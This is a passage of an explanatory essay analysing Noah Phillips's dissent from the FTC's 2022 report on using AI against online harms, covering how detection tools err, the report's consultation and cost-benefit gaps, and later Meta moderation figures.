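# Noah Phillips's dissent from the FTC's 2022 report on using AI against online harms

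## What Congress asked, what the FTC answered, and how the commissioners voted

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent its report *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation* to Congress in June 2022. Congress had asked whether and how artificial intelligence (AI) could help against scams, fake reviews, child sexual abuse material, election disinformation and other online harms. The FTC warned that lawmakers should be very careful about requiring such tools or relying on them too heavily. Four of the five commissioners voted to send the report. The fifth, Noah Phillips, generally agreed with the warning but voted no because he thought the agency had not done the study Congress ordered.

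The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. The president nominates its five commissioners, the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms, and the president picks one as chair. By law, no more than three may belong to one party, according to the FTC's page about the commissioners. They decide by majority vote, and any of them may publish a statement with the vote, called a concurring statement if they voted yes with reservations or for different reasons, and a dissent if they voted no. In June 2022 the three Democrats were Lina Khan, who chaired the agency, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The two Republicans were Phillips and Christine Wilson, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth (2022). President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld one of those firings, Slaughter's,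 in June 2026, leaving only Republicans on the commission, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

Phillips was a Trump nominee whom the Senate confirmed unanimously. The FTC's biography, *Noah Joshua Phillips*, dates his service from 26 April 2018, the day he was confirmed, to 14 October 2022. Before that, he was a litigator at two law firms and then spent seven years advising Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, on antitrust, privacy and fraud, among other subjects. At the FTC he often opposed Khan. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Phillips Steps Down, Leaves Agency With Republican Vacancy* (2022) called him an antagonist of the chair and recalled that he had twice voted against the agency's monopolization case against Meta. It was therefore not rare for Phillips to vote no, and he did so on the AI report about four months before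 he left.

### The request

The study began as the Countering Online Harms Act, a bill by Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican. House members folded it into the American COMPETE Act, a larger package meant to get technology into use, which ordered studies of AI, quantum computing, blockchain, 3D printing and several other technologies. In the floor debate of 29 September 2020, printed in the Congressional Record (2020), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who led the package, presented it as a way to remove barriers to new technology and keep the United States ahead of China. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, also spoke for the package and singled out the online-harms study. He said that disinformation was spreading, that foreign meddling in elections was picking up again, and that the country needed to use "all the tools at our disposal".

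The package became law on 27 December 2020 as part of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, which is why many accounts speak of a request in the 2021 Appropriations Act. The wording of the online-harms study came through from the House version almost untouched. In section 1501(j) of the *American COMPETE Act* (2020), the U.S. Congress told the FTC to consider "whether and how" AI could help to find harmful material, take it down or deal with it in some other suitable way. The request covered seven groups of harms:

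- deceptive and fraudulent content meant to scam or otherwise hurt people, including scams aimed at older people
- manipulated content meant to mislead, such as deepfake videos and fake reviews
- websites and apps with interfaces designed to mislead or exploit their users
- illegal content, under which Congress listed opioid sales, child sexual exploitation and abuse, revenge pornography, harassment, cyberstalking, hate crimes, incitement of violence and the glorification of violence or gore
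- the use of online platforms by terrorists and violent extremists, for example to spread propaganda
- disinformation campaigns that use inauthentic accounts or individuals to influence US elections
- the sale of counterfeit products.

These harms are an odd assortment to assign to one agency. Some are serious crimes, others are consumer deception, and much election disinformation is speech that the US Constitution protects. The FTC routinely deals with fake reviews but not with terrorist propaganda. *FTC Cautions Against Use Of AI To Combat Online Harms* (2022), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, reports that the FTC's staff said only a few of the harms fall within the agency's consumer protection mission, and that they preferred to defer to other parts of government where those knew more.

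Congress also required the report to include the results of the study and recommendations on how AI may be used against the harms, on reasonable policies, practices and procedures for using it, and on "any legislation that may advance the adoption and use" of AI for the purpose. The word "whether" left the FTC free to conclude that AI is of little use against a given harm, and "any legislation" left it free to find that no new law was needed. Yet Congress framed all three sets of recommendations around using AI more, and requested none on how to restrain it. An agency with serious doubts about the technology could answer the question Congress asked or the one it thought Congress should have asked. Much of the later disagreement was about this choice.

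Congress gave the FTC a year for the study and up to six months more for the report. If the FTC used the whole year, the report was due by 27 June 2022, and the agency published it on 16 June. Section 1501(j) did not specify a method for the study. For several other studies in the same act, including the one on the AI industry, Congress told the agencies to survey the industry "through outreach to participating entities".

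### The answer

The FTC announced the report in a press release that urged policymakers to use "great caution" about relying on AI as a policy solution. The report itself urges caution about mandating the tools and over-relying on them. The staff resisted the idea that Congress could hand the problem to software, though they did not propose that companies stop using AI to look for harmful content. They judged the tools "largely rudimentary" (a phrase quoted by Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz) and thought that in some cases they might never be a fit substitute for human judgment.

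The FTC's main concerns were inaccuracy, bias and surveillance. Detection tools make mistakes, and the FTC attributed many of them to how developers build the tools, so it did not expect minor improvements to eliminate them. Developers can also build their own assumptions into a tool, or train it on data that represent some groups poorly, which may lead to discrimination against people the law protects or the removal of legitimate speech. Building these tools takes vast amounts of data, and improving them takes still more, which gives companies a reason to collect more information about their users. A company that tries to reduce its tool's errors may therefore watch people more closely.

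The report covers more than these worries. Hendrix (2022), in *FTC Issues Report On Using AI to Address Online Harms*, a summary for the site Tech Policy Press, describes how the report discusses the harms that Congress named and then makes recommendations. The staff first advised against over-relying on detection tools. They then called for human oversight of the tools' decisions, but warned that merely placing people in oversight roles is insufficient. They also recommended transparency and accountability (access for outside researchers, audits, protection for auditors and whistleblowers), responsible data science, and measures that platforms can take short of removing a post, such as slowing the spread of something going viral. The staff pointed out that search engines, app stores, game platforms, internet service providers and government agencies could use AI against online harms too,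 not only social media companies.

Congress had asked for laws that would advance the use of AI against online harms, but the FTC instead suggested that lawmakers consider legal frameworks to keep AI tools from causing harm themselves. It reasoned in part that the large platforms were already using the tools and needed no encouragement. It also argued, in a passage Hendrix quotes from the report, that platforms themselves amplify many of these harms "by design and for profit", with technology that depends on AI. Khan (2022) made a similar point in her statement on the day of the vote, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation Report*. She said that almost all of the listed harms are much older than the internet, but that newer technologies seem to play a key role in making many of them worse.

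### How a detection tool works, and why it errs

A detection tool is software that flags content as likely to be harmful. Some of these tools, such as lists of banned words, are so simple that they hardly count as AI. The ones that matter most here are classifiers, which developers train on examples. For instance, a simple classifier might recognize cats in photographs.

To build one, developers collect many photographs and have people label each as showing a cat or not. They feed the photographs to a model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. For each photograph, the function produces a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the picture is to show a cat. When the score doesn't match the label, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the score closer. After many rounds, the scores fit the labels well. The developers then test the model on labeled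 photographs they held back from training.

No one writes down what a cat is. The model contains only statistical patterns from the training pictures, and those patterns may be the wrong ones. If nearly all the cats in the pictures were lying on sofas, the model may give a low score to a cat in long grass and a high score to a small dog on a sofa. Missing the cat is a false negative, and flagging the dog as a cat is a false positive. When a model is used to detect scam messages or threats, a false negative is harmful content that stays up, and a false positive is harmless content that a platform may take down.

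Developers have to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool flags an item. Lowering it catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content, while raising it reduces both. A better model makes this tradeoff less severe, but as long as the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap, no threshold can catch all the harmful items without flagging some harmless ones.

This problem is worse when harmful posts are rare. In a hypothetical set of one million posts, 1,000 are harmful. A tool that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest would find 900 harmful posts, miss 100, and flag 9,990 harmless ones. About eleven of every twelve flagged posts would be harmless, even though the tool seems very accurate. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. If a person checks each one, the main burden is labor. If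 the platform deletes them all automatically, it removes nearly 10,000 harmless posts.

Online harms are also harder to classify than cats. People mostly agree on what a cat is, but those who label posts as hateful or misleading may disagree, and the model learns from whatever they decide. New kinds of harmful content keep appearing, and a tool trained before 2020 had no examples of false claims about COVID-19. Meaning depends on context. In an FTC example that Hendrix quotes, a tool that searches for the words or images of extremist incitement ends up blocking members of the victimized community who are discussing how to respond. A fake review may read exactly like a real one, because what makes it fake is a fact about its author that doesn't appear in the text. People who post harmful content also try to get around the tool, sometimes with just typos and euphemisms, according to a law-firm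 summary on JD Supra.

None of this applies equally to all seven groups. According to the same summary, the FTC found AI effective at detecting harms that can be identified without context, such as illegal goods for sale and child sexual abuse material. An image of child abuse is illegal no matter who posts it or what they write beside it. The staff therefore wanted each harm considered individually, because errors that people would tolerate in searching for child abuse material may be unacceptable in policing political argument.

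### The vote and the dissent

The commissioners voted 4-1 at an open meeting, with Khan, Slaughter, Bedoya and Wilson in favor and Phillips against. Each of the five published a statement. Wilson's was a critical concurrence, and the summary on JD Supra attributes several criticisms of the report to both her and Phillips. The two Republicans thus had much the same complaints but cast opposite votes, so party alone does not explain the result, and the majority was less content than the 4-1 vote suggests.

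This description of the dissent relies on published accounts. The most direct is a Broadband Breakfast news story, *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms Did Not Consult Outside Experts* (2022), which quotes Phillips at some length. The JD Supra summary covers more of the argument but merges his views with Wilson's, so it is a less certain guide to what he himself said.

Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz quote Phillips as "generally agree[ing] with the topline conclusion", which in context is the call for caution. He disagreed with how the agency had reached it. "I do not believe we conducted the requisite study," he wrote, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, and he added that the report did not take sufficient care to answer what Congress had asked. He thought the staff had written a kind of literature review when they should have consulted the companies that use these tools,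 and he found no serious cost-benefit analysis in the report. He also objected to some of the recommendations, including one on warning people about false claims in advance.

Phillips's two positions are compatible, since a warning against over-reliance on AI can be sound even if the agency's evidence for it is thin. But because he accepted the general conclusion, his case depends on whether a fuller study would have told Congress something it needed and did not get, such as which of the seven groups of harms AI handles well enough to be worth its mistakes.

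## Did the FTC carry out the study Congress required?

Phillips gave several reasons for claiming that the FTC had not done the required study. According to Broadband Breakfast, he said the agency had 12 months to seek input from "all relevant stakeholders", and he would have liked the staff to interview or survey market participants. He thought they had focused on the technology itself, when the experience of those who use it against online harms was "precisely what Congress asked us to evaluate". He was also concerned about how much the agency cited itself.

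Phillips makes a legal complaint and also criticizes the quality of the study. A poor study can still meet an agency's legal duty, so the legal complaint could fail even if his other criticisms are right.

### What the law required

Section 1501(j) did not specify a method, so it did not require the FTC to interview or survey anyone. A careful review of published research is a study in the ordinary sense of the word.

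The rest of section 1501 supports this reading. Congress ordered eight other studies and required an industry survey for each. For the study of the AI industry, it also told the agencies to consult the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It gave no such instruction for the online-harms study. American courts often presume that Congress acts deliberately when it includes a requirement in one part of a law and omits it from another. The presumption is weaker than usual here because the online-harms study began as a separate bill, so the difference may reflect only who drafted it. The surveys also had a different purpose, largely to map an industry and the rules that apply to it.

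Broadband Breakfast therefore went beyond the statute when it wrote that the FTC had not consulted outside experts "as Congress asked". In the words it quotes, Phillips makes a narrower and better argument, that Congress wanted to know about the use of AI against these harms and that the people using it are the ones who know. Congress asked for recommendations on "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for using AI, and it is hard to recommend procedures to companies without finding out which ones they already follow. Some of that is in published research, but companies keep much of it to themselves. Talking to them would have served the purpose of the request, even though its wording did not require it.

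Congress had also given the FTC a convenient way to do so. Subsection (k) let the FTC and the Commerce Department combine any of the studies after notifying two congressional committees, so they could have added questions about detection tools to the survey of the AI industry they already had to conduct. But the FTC was jointly responsible with Commerce for four of the other studies, all due within the same year, and Congress made the whole program subject to available appropriations.

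The 12 months Phillips cites are the time Congress allowed for the study itself; it allowed another six for the report. The FTC published the report eleven days before the last possible date. But the six months ran from the day the staff completed the study, so the FTC met both limits only if that day fell between 16 and 27 December 2021. Its press release gave no completion date. In the published accounts, Phillips objects that the staff had time to ask people but spent it reading, and does not complain that the report was late.

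### Whom the staff consulted

Khan described the work differently on the day of the vote, thanking the staff for "both deep research and extensive interviews with stakeholders, including government partners". If that is right, the report was more than a literature review.

On page 4 of the report, the staff listed the outside bodies they had consulted, all federal: the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm) and the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinated federal work on AI from the White House. Phillips and Wilson said that the staff had not consulted any internet platform about how well AI works, according to *FTC: Companies Should Use Caution When Relying on AI Tools*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight that merges the two commissioners' criticisms.

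Khan and Phillips could both be right if the stakeholders the staff interviewed were mostly or only government officials and included none of the companies Phillips had in mind. Khan's word "including" suggests that the staff also spoke to others, but she named no one and gave no number. Page 4 doesn't prove that the staff spoke only to officials, since companies sometimes talk to regulators on condition of anonymity.

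Still, the evidence suggests Phillips was right that the agency had not consulted the platforms. If it had, his objection gave Khan good reason to say so. Khan also praised the staff for detailing "the current state of findings and research", which is a fair description of a literature review.

The open meeting could have cleared this up, but its format prevented that. According to JD Supra's *The 13th Public Commission Meeting*, a law firm's account, an FTC staff member presented the report and each of the five commissioners then spoke, with no discussion between commissioners and staff. Nobody asked Michael Atleson, the staff member whom Khan credited as the main author, which companies he had talked to. Slaughter disputed Phillips's concerns about what had gone into the study. The account then describes her worry that AI can lead to discriminatory outcomes, but it records no answer from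 her about the interviews.

The list on page 4 shows that the FTC did consult experts outside the agency, so the broadest version of the complaint is wrong. The agencies it named were sensible choices for some of the harms. Homeland Security works on terrorism, the State Department follows foreign propaganda, and DARPA has funded research on detecting manipulated images and video. But none of them runs a marketplace full of fake reviews or screens millions of advertisements for scams each day. The gap in outside expertise was therefore widest for consumer deception, the part of the request closest to the FTC's own mission.

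### How often the FTC cited its own people

Holland & Knight report the complaint about self-reference in more detail than Broadband Breakfast does. In their account, the two commissioners said that the staff frequently cited the work and opinions of current FTC employees, and that the amount of this called the report's objectivity into question. The report's notes make it possible to check how frequent it was. Five people who were at the FTC when the report came out appear in them as follows:

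| Person cited | Notes | Number of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rebecca Kelly Slaughter | 13, 240, 247, 286, 287, 288 | 6 |
| Meredith Whittaker | 252, 314, 351 | 3 |
| Olivier Sylvain | 23, 229 | 2 |
| Rashida Richardson | 7, 245 | 2 |
| Samuel Levine | 306 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 |

The notes are numbered up to at least 351, so these 14 make up at most 4 percent of the total, which is a small share given that the complaint is about quantity. However, the count covers only these five people, and including the agency's own reports and enforcement cases would raise it.

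The citations are also unevenly spread, with three in the first 23 notes, eleven in note 229 or later, and none in between. The staff discussed the harms before making their recommendations, so the gap probably covers much of their evidence on how AI performs against particular harms. If so, the FTC relied on its own people less for facts about detection tools than for the opening framing and the advice near the end. That would make the complaint weaker against the findings and somewhat stronger against the recommendations.

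Whether such citations show bias depends partly on who is cited. Whittaker, Sylvain and Richardson had published on technology and its harms before they joined the agency, and an outside author reviewing the same literature might well have cited them too. Khan said in her remarks that she was thrilled the FTC had built a group of technologists and researchers who specialize in AI. An agency that hires specialists will tend to find their work in the literature it reviews, and it would be odd to leave out a relevant article because its author now works there.

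The other seven notes are harder to defend this way. Slaughter voted on a report that cites her in six places, and Levine ran the Bureau of Consumer Protection, whose staff wrote it. Staff are unlikely to criticize a sitting commissioner or their own director harshly. Quoting them is proper, since officials' positions are part of the policy debate, but their agreement with the report is not independent support for it.

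The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to the three scholars. The agency's leaders chose whom to hire, and they could have chosen people whose views they already shared. That bias would show up more in which outsiders the staff left out than in how often they cited colleagues, and counting notes can't detect it. A count also gives a passing reference the same weight as the main support for a conclusion.

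The staff did cite some of the companies' public statements, so the report included some of the platforms' side. But a company decides what to put in a public statement, and a reader can't ask it a follow-up question. An interviewer can ask how often a tool is wrong, what the company tried before, or why it stopped publishing a figure. The company may still give a self-serving answer or none, and a regulator that wants to avoid this problem needs the power to make it answer.

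### Could the FTC have ordered companies to answer?

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to answer written questions for a study, whether or not it suspects them of breaking the law. It began a 6(b) study of large social media and video streaming companies in 2020, the year Congress ordered the online-harms study. The staff published the results of the 6(b) study on 19 September 2024, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *FTC Staff Report Warns of Privacy Risks in Social Media Companies’ AI* (2024).

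That study took at least three years and eight months, more than twice the time Congress allowed for the online-harms study and report together. If the FTC had opened a similar study on the day the request became law and worked at the same pace, it would have missed the final deadline by more than two years. In *The FTC’s New Report Reaffirms Big Tech’s Personal Data Overreach*, the advocacy group Public Knowledge described the result as "four years in the making" and found it both unsurprising and disturbing.

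The 6(b) study was mainly about how companies collect and use personal data, but it also touched on the subject of the online-harms request. In her 2024 statement on the study, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak cited one page where the staff describe companies using algorithms and AI for content moderation, and another on how people review those systems' output. This is the sort of information about company practice that Phillips found lacking in 2022, and it came about two years after he left the agency.

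Critics still complained about the evidence in the 6(b) report, even though it drew on compulsory answers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, objected in *FTC Report Built on False Assumptions and Unsubstantiated Claims* (2024) that the staff had raised concerns "without offering substantial data analysis or evidence of consumer harm". Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the report but dissented from its sections on targeted advertising and AI, and he remarked that much of what it revealed "was already widely known". Some of this is disagreement about policy, which more data would not have resolved. But the criticism suggests that the FTC could have waited until 2024, sent Congress a much better documented report, and still faced complaints that the evidence was thin.

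A smaller 6(b) study might have been quicker. The staff could have asked a handful of platforms a few questions about detection tools alone: which harms they use them for, how they measure errors, and what happens to a flagged post. Lawyers would still have negotiated over the wording of the questions and what counts as a trade secret, and the staff would have had to combine the answers to avoid exposing any company's secrets. Finishing all that in a year would have been difficult, though perhaps not impossible.

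The accounts of the dissent mention interviews and surveys, not compulsory orders. Surveys commonly take months to clear. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency must invite public comment and get approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Open-ended interviews are easier to arrange, and so is a public request for comments, which the FTC often uses in its other work. Neither would have forced a reluctant company to disclose its error rates, but the staff could have done both within the 12 months and told Congress if the platforms refused to talk.

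## Did the report weigh what AI achieves against what it costs?

Phillips also faulted the report for lacking a serious cost-benefit analysis of using AI against online harms, according to Broadband Breakfast. Holland & Knight report that he and Wilson complained more specifically that the staff sometimes concluded AI was ineffective because it had not completely eliminated the harmful content. If the staff did reason that way, they made a mistake. Few people would switch off their spam filter because it lets some junk mail through.

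A cost-benefit analysis weighs a tool's benefits against its costs, including its errors, relative to a stated alternative. According to Holland & Knight, the two commissioners wanted to know whether the time and money saved by using AI outweigh the harm from content it misses. This comparison is too narrow because it leaves out false positives, which were among the staff's main worries. It also lacks a stated alternative, and a missed post counts against the tool only if the alternative would have caught it. Careful human review might catch many posts that a tool misses, but a platform with no moderation would have left all of them up.

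### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users publish 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 of them harmful, and that a detection tool catches 60 percent of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 15,900 | 984,100 | 1,000,000 |

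Someone who shares Phillips's view would point to the 6,000 harmful posts the tool found and the labor it saved. At 30 seconds a post, people would need about 8,300 hours to read everything but only about 130 to check the flagged posts. Someone who shares the staff's view would point out, also correctly, that 4,000 harmful posts are still up and most of the flagged posts are harmless.

To decide whether to use it, a platform needs to know more than these counts. If it deletes every flagged post automatically, let *h* be the average harm it prevents by deleting a harmful post, *f* the average harm it does by deleting a harmless one, and *C* the cost of running the tool. Compared with doing nothing, the tool is worth using if

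6,000*h* > 9,900*f* + *C*.

If the running cost is small, *h* has to be at least 1.65 times *f*. Credible threats of violence would almost certainly meet that threshold, but misleading jokes about a candidate might not. If people check the flagged posts before they are removed, and judge correctly, the 9,900*f* largely disappears, but the platform pays for 2.65 checks per harmful post found. *h* also depends on how many people see a post before it comes down, which the table doesn't show.

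### Fake reviews, violence and child abuse material

The complaint is strongest on fake reviews. The staff inferred from the persistence of fake reviews that detection is "still not good enough". But the number of fake reviews also depends on how many people post them and what platforms do about the ones they find. The consumer advocacy group Consumer Reports (2024) blamed their persistence on a lack of consequences for violators, including platforms that tolerate or even facilitate the abuse. If that is right, a better tool might change little, because a platform can detect a fake review and still leave it up.

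The supply of fake reviews can also grow while detection improves. Consumer Reports commented on the FTC's proposed settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce unlimited reviews from a little input. To judge how well detection worked, the FTC staff would have needed to estimate how many fake reviews people would see without it.

The report's better argument, as Holland & Knight describes it, was that AI is often unreliable at understanding context and so typically can't detect fraud and fake reviews effectively. That is a reason to doubt the tools, however many fake reviews there are online. But it doesn't show whether they catch enough fake reviews to be worth their cost, and a tool that isn't good enough to use alone may be well worth using alongside other checks.

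On violence, the staff cited leaked Facebook documents. According to one from March 2021, the company was removing only 0.6 percent of violating content. Another, from April 2020, recorded a 19 percent cut in the prevalence of graphic violence. These figures measure different things, so moderation can look nearly useless by the first and fairly helpful by the second.

The 0.6 percent is a share of posts, whereas prevalence is a share of views. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, wrote in October 2021 that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by nearly half in a year, to 0.05 percent, or five of every 10,000 views of content on Facebook. He called prevalence the most important metric for hate speech. Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group, disputed that and said outsiders could not verify the number.

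A platform can remove very few harmful posts and still reduce prevalence a good deal, because a small number of posts get much of the attention. For example, 1,000 violent posts might otherwise receive 100,000 views in total, with six viral posts accounting for 19,000 of them. If the platform removes only those six before anyone sees them, it has removed 0.6 percent of the posts. Prevalence falls by 19 percent if people view nonviolent content instead. A platform can also cut prevalence without removing anything, by showing violent posts to fewer people.

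The leaked figures also come from different years, and the removal rate is a level while the 19 percent cut is a change. The low removal rate may partly reflect a high threshold, if Facebook let its tools delete only posts they rated as nearly certain violations. Neither figure includes the number of harmless posts Facebook took down, so neither can show whether its tools did more good than harm. Still, by citing the 19 percent cut, the staff gave Congress evidence of a benefit as well as evidence of how much harmful content remained.

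On child sexual abuse material, the FTC staff came close to the sort of judgment Phillips wanted, accepting that automated detection may be clearly the best method. Platforms find much of the known material by comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. This matching makes few mistakes, each image it finds matters a great deal, and the alternative is to have people search by eye. The staff didn't need precise numbers to see that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. However, fingerprint matching is much simpler than the trained classifiers that platforms use to recognize new material or hateful language, so its success is little reason to trust those classifiers.

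### What the staff could say in their defense

The staff were also concerned that errors fall more heavily on minority groups, which an overall total of harms and benefits would not show. In the invented example, suppose 100,000 of the harmless posts come from speakers of a dialect that the tool handles badly, and it wrongly flags 4 percent of them. That accounts for 4,000 of the 9,900 false positives. The other 5,900 are spread over 890,000 posts, a rate of about 0.7 percent. The tool's overall false positive rate is still 1 percent, but a harmless post in the dialect is about six times as likely to be flagged as any other harmless post.

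Holland & Knight describe another example from the report, in which AI can map the networks behind harmful content across several platforms but may also identify marginalized people who are using protected channels to talk about authoritarian regimes. Being identified could be much worse for them than losing a post. An analyst can count errors separately for each group and give some errors more weight, but someone still has to decide whether a benefit to most users justifies a burden on a few. At the open meeting, Bedoya discussed good uses of machine learning and then emphasized that language-processing tools can make mistakes, according to JD Supra.

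The staff also argued that platforms withhold the data needed to measure the benefits. This is a fair reason for not having produced a total in dollars, though a less convincing one from an agency that apparently hadn't asked the platforms for the data. The missing data is also a reason to be careful about negative findings. Holland & Knight summarize the FTC as finding that AI "has not significantly curtailed online harms overall". To know that, the staff would have needed to estimate how much harm there would be without AI, which depends on the same data. They could instead have used an inequality like the one above to work out how harmful a type of post would have to be for a tool with a given error rate to be worth using. That requires assumptions, but readers can see them and disagree.

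The staff recognized that people cannot review everything users post, so they were not asking platforms to replace AI with human moderators. But that limit also supports Phillips's case, because it means the realistic alternative to a flawed tool is often much less moderation. A tool that misses 40 percent of harmful posts may look quite good by comparison.

How much the missing analysis matters depends on the decision Congress had to make. A law requiring detection tools would apply even where they work badly, so the staff could reasonably advise against one after showing that the tools make serious errors and their benefits are uncertain. Phillips accepted that general conclusion. But a lawmaker who wanted to know where it was worth spending more on AI needed at least a rough comparison of the harms, and the staff offered little basis for one on fake reviews.

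### Cleaning up after the platforms' own AI

The staff also questioned how Congress had framed the problem. They argued that platforms amplify many of the listed harms for profit, through the AI that chooses what each person sees. If so, a platform's detection tools address harms that the same company's technology makes worse. Khan welcomed the point and added that the agency should learn more about this area, including the business models that encourage these practices.

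This suggests another alternative to include in the cost-benefit comparison. If a platform's recommendations spread harmful posts, changing the recommendations might reduce the harm more cheaply than a better detection tool would, and without deleting anything. Some estimate of the savings and the reduction in harm would have made the staff's argument more useful to Congress. The argument is also limited because a recommendation system and a detection tool do different jobs, and harm done by one doesn't make the other less accurate. A platform that wants to stop recommending harmful posts has to identify them first, often with a detection tool.

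Phillips complained in his dissent that "the report reads as a general indictment of the technology itself", according to *A Tribute to FTC Commissioner Noah Phillips* (2022) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. He may have had the passage about profit in mind, but ITIF doesn't connect the two, and neither the news story nor the law-firm accounts of the dissent mention an objection to that passage. ITIF described the report as being about "the online harms artificial intelligence can generate", but Congress had requested almost the reverse, a report on using AI against online harms.

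The word "general" is too strong. The staff accepted automated detection of child abuse material and illegal goods and, according to Holland & Knight, found AI effective at preventing the accidental release of harmful information. Phillips had more reason to complain about the report's balance, because the staff described the tools' faults at length but seldom estimated what the tools achieved.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

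Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since published some of the figures the staff lacked. In January 2025 it loosened its content rules to reduce moderation errors and allow more political discussion, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had raised the thresholds of its automated systems and in some cases required several layers of review before removing a post. By the next quarter it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

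A higher threshold normally means missing more harmful content. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta attributed both increases at least partly to people sharing more of such content. The higher thresholds may have contributed too, but it's impossible to tell from these figures. If the thresholds did contribute, Meta made far fewer mistaken removals in exchange for perhaps two or three more views of harmful content in every 10,000. Some people would find that acceptable, though people who were bullied would probably be less likely to.

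Meta's error rate also depends heavily on whether one divides its mistakes by removals or by all content. About one in ten removals was a mistake, but mistaken removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content users produced, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content each quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and one in 1,000 of even 200 billion would be 200 million. The same publication disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025, so a quarterly average can include short periods that were much worse.

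Precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The tool in the invented example would have a precision of only 38 percent if the platform deleted everything the tool flagged. But precision doesn't measure how much harmful content a platform misses, and Meta could raise its precision by removing only the most obvious cases.

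Some evidence also suggests that newer AI has helped. The FTC published its report about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta now uses large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to moderate content, and credits them with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. But nudity is easier to recognize than a fake review, so this doesn't settle the staff's doubts about using AI against harms that depend on context. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16 percent to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributed to world events.

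Meta's figures also support the staff's argument that outsiders need access to data. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of several kinds of harmful content rose. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labeled the samples. Readers who see only the totals can't tell how much of such a change is real. Prevalence also covers only content that breaks Meta's current rules, so a post no longer counts once the company decides to allow it.

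A dispute in June 2026 involved similar differences in measurement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that threats against US lawmakers had risen sharply after Meta eased its moderation, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both could be right, since threats against a few hundred politicians could multiply without visibly changing an average over everything people view on the platform.

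## Phillips's objections to the recommendations

Phillips also objected to some of the report's advice, and Wilson made two of the same points in her statement. Both thought that companies following the advice might become easier targets for the FTC, and that warning people in advance about merely doubtful claims could cause free-speech problems. The published accounts include less about what Phillips thought of the staff's answer on legislation.

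### What the staff recommended

The staff wanted people to oversee the decisions of detection tools. According to Holland & Knight, they called for training to correct reviewers' own biases and their tendency to defer to the software. A reviewer who approves nearly everything the tool flags adds cost without catching the tool's mistakes.

The staff wanted companies to make the tools more transparent by telling consumers how AI affects their rights and giving outside researchers usable data. They also recommended regular audits, which examine what a model produces, and algorithmic impact assessments, which evaluate a system before, during or after its use. Companies would document the results in a standard form and offer redress to people harmed by a wrong decision.

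Platforms can also intervene without removing a post, for example by labeling it or putting a warning screen in front of it. The staff didn't expect this to stop people who spread false information on purpose. They also discussed tools that let users filter what they see, as well as authentication methods that show where an image or video came from and whether anyone has altered it. They advised Congress to be careful about legislation.

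### Could following the advice expose a company to penalties?

Holland & Knight attributes this objection to Phillips and Wilson together. In a note, the firm illustrates it with the FTC's 2021 case against OpenX, an online advertising exchange, but does not say whether either commissioner cited the case in 2022.

OpenX ran automated auctions for advertising space on websites and in apps. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires parental consent before a company collects personal information from children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to companies that knowingly collect children's data. OpenX didn't make the apps, so the FTC's case depended on showing that OpenX had "actual knowledge" that some of them were for children.

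OpenX advertised that its staff reviewed every site and app. The reviewers were supposed to flag those aimed at children so that the exchange would exclude them. The FTC alleged that they had reviewed hundreds of apps with descriptions such as "for toddlers" and "preschool learning" without flagging them. OpenX then passed the children's data to other companies, which used it to target advertisements. The FTC said OpenX knew whom the apps were for because it had reviewed them. The settlement set a penalty of $7.5 million but suspended $5.5 million because of the company's finances, according to Hunton.

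Holland & Knight point out that only the human review supplied the knowledge needed for penalties under COPPA, so OpenX might have avoided them by relying entirely on automated systems. If a person or a program flags a children's app, the exchange excludes it and no violation follows. But if a person fails to flag the app, the company may be liable for what that person saw, while if a program misses it, the company can say it never knew the app was for children.

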